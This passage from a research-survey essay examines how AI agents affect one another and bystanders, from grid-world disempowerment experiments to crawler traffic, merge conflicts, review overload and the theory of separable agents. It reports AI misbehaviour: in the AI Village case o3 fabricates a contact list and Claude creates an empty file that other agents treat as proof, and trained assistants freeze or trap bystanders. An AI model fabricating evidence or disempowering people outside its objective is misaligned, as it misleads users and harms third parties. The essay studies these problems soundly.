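Theory does not settle the question either. Jacob Stavrianos proposed a different definition of power for several agents, as the most reward a player can expect given the others' strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals. He proved that in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, the players' total power is never less than the fixed sum of their rewards, and equals it exactly when every player responds optimally to the rest. Two beginners at chess may both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes. As they improve, their total power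 falls toward the fixed sum. This result covers only opposed goals, and Stavrianos only speculates about cases between opposed and identical goals, such as unrelated ones.

### An assistant, its user and a bystander

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose objective concerns only one of two people sharing a space. The other is a *bystander*, whom the agent affects but whose interests its objective leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

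Their measure compares the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant, $\pi_A$, with its empowerment under a reference assistant, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

$J_B$ is the sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over time, with later steps counting for less. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when actions that increase the user's long-run empowerment and reduce the bystander's lead to this outcome. If the trained assistant takes such actions often enough, and the resulting losses outweigh anything the bystander gains from the assistant's other behavior, the bystander ends up disempowered. For example, suppose the trained assistant takes five more of these actions than the reference assistant would, each reducing the bystander's empowerment by at least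 0.2 bits, and its other behavior gives back at most 0.6 bits. The bystander then loses at least 0.4 bits.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which include a limit on the gains that would be hard to know in advance. It is useful because it directs attention to how often an assistant takes actions that help the user but harm the bystander. A layout may offer many opportunities for such actions, but they do no harm unless the assistant takes them.

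Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes, to measure how often disempowerment occurs. A simulated user and bystander each walk towards a goal cell, which moves once they reach it. An assistant learns to help the user through reinforcement learning.

They generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability. The least capable assistant has a body on the grid and can only push boxes next to it. The second can also pull boxes. The third has no body and can move any box at any time, and the most capable can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

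In each condition, Yang and colleagues trained assistants with two objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, which requires no knowledge of the user's goal. The other was to infer the goal and help the user reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| Assistant's capability | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
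| Pushes adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Pushes and pulls adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box, no body | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The user and the bystander earn separate rewards, and neither objective refers to the bystander. So an assistant can take away a bystander's options by serving someone else.

Under the paper's definition, any decrease counts as disempowerment, however small. If an assistant made no systematic difference to the bystander, small random differences could still produce a decrease in about half of the layouts, so a rate of 43% or 56% is weak evidence that assistants tend to disempower bystanders. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence, as is the contrast between 96% and 27% for assistants with the same abilities.

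### Why capability does not predict the rate

The most capable assistant has the lowest rate of harm with the empowerment objective but the highest with the goal-inference objective, so more capable assistants do not always do more harm.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the ability to freeze the bystander is useful only for some objectives. An assistant that infers the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. An assistant that calculates the user's empowerment assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for the movements and has less reason to stop them.

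Greater ability can also give an assistant more ways to help without doing harm. An assistant with a body takes up a cell and has to leave boxes near where it found them. A bodiless assistant that can move any box can clear the user's path from anywhere. This may be why the rate under the empowerment objective falls from 56% to 31% when the assistant loses its body. The difference between the two objectives' rates was statistically clear only when the assistant had no body.

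In layouts with especially severe disempowerment, the mechanism differed between conditions. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did this when it maximised the user's empowerment but not when it inferred the user's goal. An assistant that could both push and pull boxes rearranged them to form a narrow passage and stood in it. The most capable assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

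In the layout where the assistant could move any box but had no freeze action, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so clearing it brought no benefit. Whether this is disempowerment depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues' reference assistant acts at random, so it sometimes frees the bystander by accident. The trained assistant leaves the bystander worse off than that reference does, but no worse off than an assistant that does nothing.

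Another reason capability does not predict the rate is that the random reference assistant has the same abilities as the trained one, so both assistants change from row to row of the table. If the reference assistant picks uniformly from all its actions, it will sometimes freeze the bystander for no reason in the last condition. That makes the standard easier for the trained assistant to meet, which may account for part of the low 27%.

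Yang and colleagues' estimate of empowerment is also narrower than their definition. Their program has an agent take one action, moves everyone, including the assistant, at random for the remaining two steps, and records where the agent ends up. The estimate can therefore reflect that the assistant has led the bystander into a cramped part of the grid, but not that the assistant is about to block the exit, because the program treats the assistant's later moves as random.

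The layouts are also unrepresentative of ordinary surroundings. The program that generates them gives the user few ways out and places boxes around the user so that the assistant has something to do. On a grid of 25 cells, any box the assistant moves is likely to end up near somebody. The bystander also follows a fixed rule and never learns to avoid the assistant or ask it to move. A real person might do both, although having to do so would itself be a loss.

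The objection from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also applies here. An assistant that stands on the bystander's goal blocks only one cell out of many, so it may barely affect the bystander's empowerment, yet it prevents the bystander from reaching its goal. A bystander could also lose access to half the grid without ever needing that half. A stronger test would report both the bystander's empowerment and how often it reaches its goals, and would compare the trained assistant with both a random assistant and one that does nothing.

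### Counting the bystander's empowerment too

One possible remedy is to add the bystander to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, where the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The experiment used 110 new layouts in which agents had to pick up a key before they could earn a reward at the goal.

An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned significantly more reward than under the user-only objective, but the user earned significantly less. In one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, the user and the bystander were both still better off than with a random assistant.

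The equal weights in this sum are a choice, like the choice of who yields at the ten-unit pool. Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. A paying user may object to equal weights, and bystanders who never agreed to the assistant's presence may object to a lower weight for themselves. Other objectives also account for effects on others, but this one requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take. That is easy on a grid with one bystander and about five moves, but much harder in a hospital corridor full of strangers.

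## What coupling has been observed among deployed AI agents?

Researchers can replace one assistant with another on a simulated grid and measure what a bystander loses, but they can't rerun a public website or a software company that way. So the evidence from deployed systems is mostly traffic figures, conflicting edits and queues of unread work, which often leave it unclear who restricted whom.

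### The medium behind every link

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, offers a framework for finding such cases. It calls coupled agents *linked*. Every link requires a shared medium, or *substrate*, such as a network, a communication protocol or a file system. Two agents that write to the same folder are therefore linked, even if their designers never intended them to interact.

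The framework sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may accept common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where no single authority governs them all. A company can give two of its own agents separate folders, but it can't impose that separation on agents run by others.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, few deliberately connected their agents. Agents working for different people in one company were more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so a list of intended connections would not include this coupling.

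They also argue that agents that are safe individually may not form a safe system. For example, a shared record can become inaccurate even though each agent reasons validly from what it finds there. They cite a recorded case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

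Each agent lost more than eight hours. The agents clearly affected one another through the knowledge channel. But one agent invented the list and another invented the file, so the case doesn't show a medium failing while every agent does its job well.

Other examples in this literature are invented. Reid and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a contractor a business-class flight from the wrong airport because another agent left out details. The example illustrates poor communication and involves no harm to other travellers. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagines 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with the catch. The story illustrates how restraint can become a disadvantage, but neither it nor the phantom restaurant bookings described earlier are evidence that deployed agents behave this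 way.

### Crawlers and readers

The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, a library of free images and other media. Human readers share its servers and network connections with crawlers, programs that copy pages and files in bulk. In The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Foundation reported that 65% of its most expensive traffic came from bots. Its bandwidth for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs that collect images for AI models.

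In slides presented in 2025, Wikimedia put bots' share of page views at only 35%. Per page view, bots therefore generated about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as people did. This comparison is rough because some bot traffic may not count as page views. One reason for the difference is that a website can serve popular pages cheaply from stored copies, but a crawler that goes through everything also requests pages that nobody has opened recently.

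The Signpost also describes a surge that doubled the normal rate of network traffic. For about an hour, a small number of Wikimedia's connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some users. The Foundation says it can normally handle such spikes, but the higher everyday load leaves less room for them.

Suppose a connection can carry 100 units of traffic, and readers normally use 45 while crawlers use 15. If a news event doubles the readers' traffic to 90, the total reaches 105 and pages slow down. Without the crawlers, the readers' traffic would still fit. The crawlers are doing exactly what they did the day before, but they harm readers only when readers need the spare capacity.

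One could fairly call this ordinary congestion, which is still an externality. The harm came from the crawlers' combined volume, and nothing suggests that they were responding to one another. A large enough crowd of people would fill the same connection. Unlike ordinary readers, though, the people who deploy crawlers have a practical alternative to loading individual pages. As Willison (2025) points out, Wikipedia offers bulk downloads, so there is little excuse for crawling it page by page.

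The recorded harm to readers was small, with pages loading slowly for some of them for an hour. The effect on the Foundation's staff was more lasting, as they spent significant time and resources responding to non-human traffic.

### Two changes to the same code

Programmers who share a codebase usually work on separate copies. A *pull request* proposes merging one programmer's changes into the main version. Two pull requests can each work alone but conflict, for instance because both rewrite the same line. Once the project merges one, somebody has to rework the other before merging it. As at the ten-unit pool, whoever goes first gets what they want and leaves the other worse off.

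Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five AI coding products in 2,807 code repositories. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two of these pull requests were open at the same time. They then tried to merge 747 pairs of these overlapping pull requests, one pair per repository.

| Pairs of pull requests | Pairs they could test | Pairs that conflicted |
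|---|---|---|
| Same product | 601 | 19.8% |
| Different products | 115 | 41.7% |

Only 0.5% of the pairs open at the same time came from different products, so most of the potential collisions were between agents of the same product. Such agents may have the same training, but an agent cannot tell from this what another is editing.

In 57.6% of the conflicts, both agents had changed the same part of a file. In another 26.8%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1%, both had created the same file with different contents. Agents interfered with one another's work by creating and deleting files as well as by editing the same lines.

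Xu and colleagues took one pair from each repository, so 19.8% is not the rate for all pairs, most of which may come from a few busy projects. Repositories that use several products may also be busier or more complex, which could explain the higher rate for mixed pairs. A conflict in a test merge may have caused no trouble in practice if the project rejected one of the two changes anyway.

But the test detects only conflicts in the text of the code. If one agent changes a function to require an extra input and another adds code that calls the function the old way, the changes may merge cleanly and still break the program. Xu and colleagues therefore regard their conflict rates as a lower bound on the friction between such changes.

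In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found that 27.67% of 107,026 pull requests by agents conflicted with the main version of the code. They left out pull requests that projects had already merged, so this is not the rate for agents' pull requests in general. Some of these conflicts may be between an agent and a human, because a person could have made the change in the main version. The conflict rate was 9.9% for pull requests that changed about 2 lines and nearly 30% for those that changed about 25.

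Code conflicts are the clearest example here of deployed agents interfering with each other. But programmers have had merge conflicts for decades, and version-control software exists partly to catch them. Both datasets contain only agents' pull requests, so they can't be used to tell whether agents conflict more often than people do. The harm may also be modest. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier finding that merge conflicts accounted for a little over 1% of rejected agent pull requests. However, resolving a conflict takes time even when the change is accepted.

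### More code than reviewers can read

Even without a conflict, another programmer often has to review a pull request before the project merges it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

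The company did not limit its developers' use of AI tools, so one developer's use did not reduce how much another could use. Average spending on one of these tools, Claude Code, rose from \$42 to \$856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. But the company could not buy more of its reviewers' attention in the same way.

Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

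These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. Pull requests without human review increased roughly ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume about three times as large. Human reviewers still looked at more pull requests than before, but they gave each one less attention. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

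Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure *oversight saturation*. Agents produce work faster than people can examine it, and people start approving it by reflex. The coupling arises because developers share reviewers. When one developer submits ten more pull requests, the reviewers have less time for everyone else's.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures can miss security flaws or code that is hard to maintain, but the automated reviewers may have done a good enough job. The study shows that human attention per change fell, but not that this left anyone worse off.

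The immediate cause was the volume of code, and the company had asked for more code. Like the case of two robots with one owner, this is closer to an internal coordination problem than to an externality between strangers. The study also covers only one company, whose developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

Hiring many new programmers would also burden reviewers, but the new programmers can review one another's work once they know the codebase. AI tools let the same people write more code without adding anyone to review it. Automated reviewers can take on the extra reviewing only to the extent that the company trusts them.

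### A month without bug reports

Volunteer projects have less control over how much work arrives. curl is a free program for transferring data, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says it may have 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a security flaw, and a small team must check whether it is real, judge its severity and write a fix. The team's time is a common-pool resource, because an hour spent on one report is not available for another and the team cannot easily stop people from submitting reports. According to LWN's report on a talk by Stenberg, someone who was banned could open a new account the next day.

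At first, curl's problem was worthless reports. The project paid for reports of genuine vulnerabilities, which encouraged people to submit whatever an AI system produced. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that curl received seven submissions in sixteen hours in January 2026. The project ended the payments soon afterwards.

The reports then improved, but the team's workload grew. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports were no longer a problem and that 15–16% of submissions now described real vulnerabilities. By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and handling them took priority over everything else in the project (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). At that rate, the team would have to assess seven or more reports a week to confirm about one vulnerability.

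Many of the other reports are also useful because they describe ordinary bugs. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once in November 2026. The team confirmed only five as vulnerabilities, but 36 of the other 40 were real bugs. In September, an Anthropic employee using the same service had found one of the most serious flaws in curl in a long time. The reports helped curl's users but overloaded its maintainers. This is a better example than AI Village of a shared resource failing while each agent does its task well, because even accurate reports can arrive faster than the team can handle them.

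In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July. The pause removed the load of reports but left the team and the code unchanged, much like the test for coupling on the simulated lake. Stenberg wrote afterwards that within days the maintainers felt free to review waiting pull requests, fill gaps in the documentation and work on neglected code. The reports had kept them from doing this work and had kept other contributors from getting their changes reviewed.

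The pause was not a controlled experiment. It was also a holiday, so open issues and pull requests rose for a time, and Stenberg described the benefits without measuring them. In August, he did not know whether attackers had gained anything from the delay. Curl is not the only project facing the load. In what Stenberg called an unscientific poll, people from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend.

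There is little sign that the reporting tools affect one another, except by finding the same bugs and sending duplicate reports. The harm comes from the volume of reports and from the people who use the tools. LWN reports that Stenberg, during the period of worthless reports, thought the problem was humans and not AI. The Anthropic findings complicate this, since curl had asked for the scan and Stenberg thought someone else would probably have found the same problems.

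The balance of effort between reporters and recipients has changed, although volunteer projects have always had more bugs than time and a sceptic could call this ordinary congestion too. Stenberg writes that a working demonstration of a flaw, once a complicated part of a reporter's job, now takes a prompt or two, but recipients still have to check each one. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked reporters to submit less serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This may spread the work among more people, but as Stenberg acknowledges, it does not reduce the work each report requires.

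## When can agents in one world be treated as separate?

Designers often plan for each agent as if it were alone, to avoid tracking every combination of the agents' states. Ten agents with four possible states each have $4^{10}$ joint states, more than a million, and every further agent multiplies that number by four. Describing each agent separately would take only ten lists of four states. Researchers have worked out when this shortcut gives correct values, but agents can still affect one another even when the values are correct.

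### Fully independent agents

Suppose agents A and B can each be in state 0 or state 1. From state 0, A moves to state 1 with probability 0.2, and B does so with probability 0.5. If the agents are fully independent, both move at once with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the same multiplication gives the probability of every other joint move. We can write A's probabilities as a matrix $P_A$, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, and B's as $P_B$. The joint matrix is then

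$$P_{AB} = P_A \otimes P_B$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by each entry of the second. If each agent's reward also depends only on its own state and action, planning for each agent alone loses nothing. Task-oriented domains, such as that of the two postmen, get a similar separation by assuming that resources are unlimited.

### Separate movements, one reward

*Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) studies teams whose members move independently but share a reward. It divides the world into one part per agent and a remainder, such as the weather or the time of day, that the agents cannot change. Its *transition-independent* systems meet Goldman and Zilberstein's condition for independent transitions, except that the remainder may also affect each agent's next state.

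One of their examples is a pair of rovers that explore adjacent areas of Mars and cannot communicate while they work. Neither can obstruct the other, but both can visit sites on the border, where a second set of data may add little. Suppose each rover has time for one site. Data from a border site are worth 10 to ground control, a second set from the same site adds 2, and each rover could instead visit a site of its own worth 6. If each rover considers only its own data, both go to the border site, for a total of 12. If one had stayed in its own area, the total would have been 16.

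Becker and colleagues give conditions for splitting the planning problem into one problem per agent. The agents must move independently, and each must fully observe its own part of the world and nothing of the others'. If one rover could leave a marker on a rock, for example, the other must be unable to detect it. The team must also do best when each agent maximises a local reward, as it does when the total reward is the sum of the local ones. The border sites violate this last condition.

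A planner can solve each one-agent problem in time polynomial in its size, but no algorithm can solve every problem in the general class that quickly, even with two agents.

Whether agents move independently can depend on how coarsely a model describes the world. In another example from Becker and colleagues, several drones can fly through the same square of a grid without interfering, because each square represents a mile of airspace. If the squares were ten metres wide, the drones would sometimes get in each other's way.

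*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) instead models robots in a common area as having states that change independently, and accounts for congestion and collision avoidance through the rewards. Taken literally, such a model lets two robots drive through each other in a corridor and receive a penalty. It may work well if the penalty keeps them apart, but it doesn't describe what happens when one robot blocks another's way.

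### One coin for both agents

Separate accounting doesn't require full independence. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, found the exact condition under which it works for two agents whose total reward is the sum of their local rewards. Let $V(s_A, s_B)$ be the total reward the pair can expect from a given joint state, with each step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. We want to know when this total splits into one part per agent:

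$$V(s_A, s_B) = V_A(s_A) + V_B(s_B)$$

Chen and Peng hold the agents' policy fixed, so the joint matrix describes both how the world responds and how the agents behave. They call the agents *separable* if this matrix is a weighted sum of independent ones,

$$P_{AB} = \sum_{j} x_j \, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1$$

and *entangled* otherwise, by analogy with quantum physics. They prove that the value splits if the agents are separable. Conversely, if the value splits for every possible choice of local rewards, the agents must be separable. The words "every possible choice" are necessary because some rewards hide the entanglement. If nobody ever earns anything, for instance, the value is zero everywhere and splits trivially.

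Consider two agents whose moves depend on the same coin. On heads both stay in their current state, and on tails both flip to the other one. If they start in the same state, they will always be in the same state, so their fates are perfectly correlated. But they are separable. If $I$ is the matrix for staying and $F$ the matrix for flipping, then

$$P_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I \otimes I + \tfrac{1}{2}\, F \otimes F$$

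Suppose A earns 1 whenever it is in state 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. After the first step, A is equally likely to be in either state, so starting in state 1 is worth 1.5 to A and starting in state 0 is worth 0.5, wherever B is. If B earns rewards in the same way, the pair's total is the sum of the two agents' separate values: 3 when both start in state 1, 2 when one does, and 1 when neither does.

To prove in general that separable agents have separate values, we calculate what A can expect by adding up the probabilities of everything B might do. These probabilities sum to 1 in each of the independent pieces, so B drops out at every step, leaving a weighted average of A's own matrices.

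Separability is a weaker condition than independent transitions, which would rule out the shared coin because we can infer from B's flip that A flipped too. Separability requires only that neither agent's *present* state and action affect the other's transition probabilities.

The weights $x_j$ can be negative. Chen and Peng give an example in which the agents' next states always differ if both agents are currently in state 1, and always match otherwise. No sum with only positive weights can reproduce this. But each agent is still equally likely to move to either state, whatever the other's present state, so the agents are separable.

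### When B's state decides A's moves

Now suppose B never moves. A flips at every step if B is in state 0 and stays where it is if B is in state 1. A's rewards and the discount factor are the same as before.

When B is in state 0, A earns a reward at every second step. If A starts in state 1, its rewards total $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = 1.33$. If it starts in state 0, the total is half as much, because the first reward comes a step later. When B is in state 1, A either earns 1 at every step, for a total of 2, or earns nothing.

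| | B in state 0 | B in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's value from state 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| A's value from state 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.67 | 2 |

If the value split into one part per agent, the difference would be $V_A(1) - V_A(0)$ in both columns. It is 0.67 in one and 2 in the other, so the agents are entangled, and how much better state 1 is for A depends on where B is. The influence is one-way, since nothing A does affects B.

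Neither example meets Chen and Peng's assumption that the system's long-run behavior doesn't depend on where it starts, but a small change to each fixes this without affecting the conclusions. If A occasionally flips alone in the coin example, the agents are still separable. If B flips with 10% probability at each step in the second example, the two differences become 0.625 and 1.875, so the agents are still entangled.

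### How far from separable?

Most real systems are entangled to some degree. Chen and Peng measure entanglement by the distance $d$ from the joint matrix to the nearest separable one:

$$E(P_{AB}) = \min_{P \text{ separable}} d(P_{AB}, P)$$

One version of this distance considers each agent in turn. For A, it looks for the best prediction of A's next step that uses only A's own state and action. $E_A$ is the largest remaining error in the probability of any outcome, over all joint states and actions. If A and B earn at most $r_A$ and $r_B$ per step, separate accounts misstate the total value by no more than

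$$\frac{4\gamma\,(E_A r_A + E_B r_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In the version of the second example where B occasionally flips, A's next state is certain once we know B's present state. Without that knowledge, the best prediction is 50–50, which is off by ½, so $E_A$ is ½. $E_B$ is zero because B ignores A. The bound on the error is therefore $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 / 0.25 = 4$.

If agent A learned only from its own experience, it would value state 1 at 1.5 and state 0 at 0.5. The true values are 1.94 and 0.06 when B is in state 1, and 1.31 and 0.69 when B is in state 0. The largest error is about 0.44. The bound of 4 is uninformative because A's value always lies between 0 and 2. Chen and Peng describe their measure as a conservative test. Low entanglement guarantees a small error, but the error can also be small when entanglement is high.

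They also show how to estimate an upper limit on the entanglement from a simulated run by averaging the prediction errors over the joint states that occur. A designer can use this estimate to judge how well separate accounts work in typical situations, but a rare situation in which they fail badly would barely affect the average.

### Many agents and a fixed budget

A health service can contact only some of its patients each day. Under an *index policy*, it gives each possible patient state a fixed priority and contacts patients in that order until it reaches its daily limit. Whether it contacts one patient depends on how many others are in higher-priority states, so the patients are coupled.

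Chen and Peng prove that under such a policy, each agent's entanglement, using the averaged version of the measure, is at most $C/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $C$ doesn't depend on $N$. The bound applies to identical agents whose states change independently once the policy has chosen their actions. It also requires two technical conditions that rule out chaotic or cyclical behavior in large populations.

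Agents can be treated as nearly separate when there are many of them, because a large group is more predictable than a small one. The number of patients in urgent states can double overnight in a group of ten, but in a group of ten thousand the share in each state hardly varies. In the larger group, a patient's own state is therefore nearly enough to predict whether that patient will get a call.

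The total error of $N$ agents grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$. If a service grows from 100 patients to 10,000, the bound on the total error becomes ten times larger, but the bound on the error per patient falls to a tenth. Chen and Peng checked this in simulations with up to 1,800 agents, each with four states, and found that the estimated entanglement fell at the predicted rate. The largest simulation had more than $10^{1000}$ joint states, but a run of 9,000 steps was enough to estimate both the entanglement and the separate values.

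### What separate accounts leave out

Suppose robot A parks permanently in the middle cell of the three-cell corridor and robot B stays stuck in the left one. Only one joint state ever occurs, and in it the transition matrix is a product of two independent ones, so the robots are perfectly separable. B's separate account would correctly show that B earns nothing from the other two cells, but not that B would have earned more there if A had parked elsewhere.

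Chen and Peng's own example of coupled but separable agents has the same feature. A ride-hailing platform assigns each incoming order at random to one of two drivers. Any order one driver gets is lost to the other, but each has a 50% chance of getting it wherever the other is, so separate accounts give the right total. If one driver left, however, the other could take every order. The theorem doesn't address this because it holds the policy fixed, and removing a driver changes the policy. Changing the dispatch rule would also change the policy. If the platform sent the nearest driver, each driver's chance of getting an order would depend on where the other was, and the two would become entangled without any change in the drivers or the city.

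A similar loss can occur even when the result for large numbers holds. Suppose the health service can call 100 of its 1,000 patients a day. If one patient's state worsens enough to move them into the top 100, another patient drops out and misses a call. That loss doesn't shrink as the service grows, while the error the theorem allows in the total increases with $\sqrt{N}$. The accounts can therefore be accurate for the service as a whole and still omit the loss one patient's call causes another.

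The theorem also requires the total reward to be a sum of the agents' separate rewards. Suppose state 1 means a server is working, and two servers share the coin from the earlier example. If a customer needs only one working server, the pair earns 1 when at least one works and nothing otherwise. Starting with both working is then worth 1.5, because from then on both are down half the time. Starting with one working and one down is worth 2, because exactly one of them works at every step. No sum of separate values can produce this, because if a working server adds more to the sum than a broken one, the sum must be highest when both work. Chen and Peng extend their error bound to such cases by adding a term for how far the reward is from a sum.

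A designer can therefore use separability to decide whether to keep one account per agent, but not whether one agent harms another. That requires comparing what happens under different behavior, as we did when A parked on the right instead of in the middle.

### Weak links over long periods

Economists faced the same problem earlier, when they wanted to study one market without modelling all the others. Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, analysed *nearly decomposable* systems, in which links are strong within each part and weak between parts. They showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent parts in the short run and like a much smaller system, with only one variable per part, in the long run.

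Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, applied the idea more widely. According to *Complex systems* (2011), his two main propositions are that each part is approximately independent of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. His example, according to Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, is heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building.

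For example, suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. The cubicles in the first room are at 30 and 20 degrees, and those in the second are at 20 and 10. The temperature gap within each room halves every minute, but the gap between the rooms' averages shrinks by only 1% a minute. After ten minutes, each room has a nearly uniform temperature, and the first is at 24.5 degrees. Someone who ignored the second room would have predicted 25, which is close. After five hours, both rooms are within about a quarter of a degree of 20, but the prediction for the first is still 25.

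To make the long-run prediction, we need to know the second room's average temperature but not how the heat was divided between its cubicles. The same can be true of programs that share a disk. Suppose one program writes a gigabyte of logs a day to a disk with 1,000 gigabytes free. For well over two years, the other programs run as if it did not exist, so a week-long test would find no coupling. Then the disk is full and none of them can save anything, no matter which program filled it or with what.

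Weak influence at each step can add up. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) calls a system *δ-dependent* if the other agents' effect on an agent's transition probabilities never exceeds a small number δ. Suppose the others have a 1% chance of diverting an agent at each step. The probability that they divert it at least once within 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%. This matters less if the agent can easily return to its course, as a robot can after losing a second at a crossing, than if it can't, as when the robot falls down a staircase.

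Chen and Peng's error bound is also much weaker for agents that care about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns at most 1 per step can have a value of up to 100, and the bound is 39,600 times the entanglement. If only A is entangled, the bound guarantees an error below 1 only when $E_A$ is below about 0.000025. The actual error may be far smaller, as in the two-state example, but a designer of long-lived agents can't rely on the bound unless the links between them are extremely weak.

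### Influence that fades with distance

Even strong links may matter little if they connect an agent only to its neighbors. In a cluster of servers, for example, each server's next state might depend only on its own state and those of its neighbors. Chen and Peng point out that an agent's entanglement then depends only on its neighbors. But a fault can still spread from neighbor to neighbor through the whole cluster.

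Guannan Qu, Adam Wierman and Na Li proved that in networks like this, the effect of distant agents on one agent's value shrinks exponentially with distance. The basic argument is simple. Suppose the servers stand in a row, each acts only on its own state, and each earns between 0 and 1 per step. A fault $d$ servers away cannot affect a server before step $d$, because it moves at most one server per step. It can therefore change that server's value by at most

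$$\gamma^d + \gamma^{d+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.5, a fault ten servers away can change the value by at most 0.002, out of a possible 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 90 out of a possible 100, and it falls below 1 only when the fault is more than 450 servers away. The limit decays exponentially with distance only because of discounting, so it is weak for a patient agent. Real disturbances may fade faster. If each server passed on only half of what it received, about a thousandth would remain after ten servers, however patient the agent was.

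Where coupling is local, a learning agent can benefit from ignoring most of the others. In *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, Zhao and Li (2026) simulated a one-step game for 20 agents on a ring, in which each agent's reward depended on its own action and those of the four nearest agents on each side. They varied how many neighbors' rewards an agent took into account when it updated its behavior. The error was smallest near the true range of four, because counting too few neighbors left out some of the agent's effects on others and counting too many added noise. The game had only one step, so influence had no time to spread further.

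Distance in these results means the number of links an influence must cross, which may have little to do with physical distance. Two robots at opposite ends of a warehouse may be many links apart if they can affect each other only by holding up the robots between them. But if they share a wireless channel or charging station, they are neighbors. A shared quota likewise makes all programs on an account neighbors, wherever they run, so none of them is far enough away to ignore.

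## Does isolating the agents remove the coupling?

Suppose we build a wall between the left and middle cells of the three-cell corridor, with robot B on the left and robot A on the other side. Nothing A does can now change where B can go, but B is permanently limited to one cell, just as it was while A was parked in the middle.

*Isolation* is an arrangement meant to leave no channel by which one agent can affect another. Computer scientists have worked out in detail what this would take, because they have tried for half a century to stop programs on one machine from leaking secrets to each other. Their work concerns information rather than options, but the two are linked. If A slows B down or fills B's storage, B can learn something about A from the delay or the error message. So an arrangement that lets B learn nothing about A also stops A from getting in B's way, at least in any way B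 could notice.

### Deleting one agent's actions

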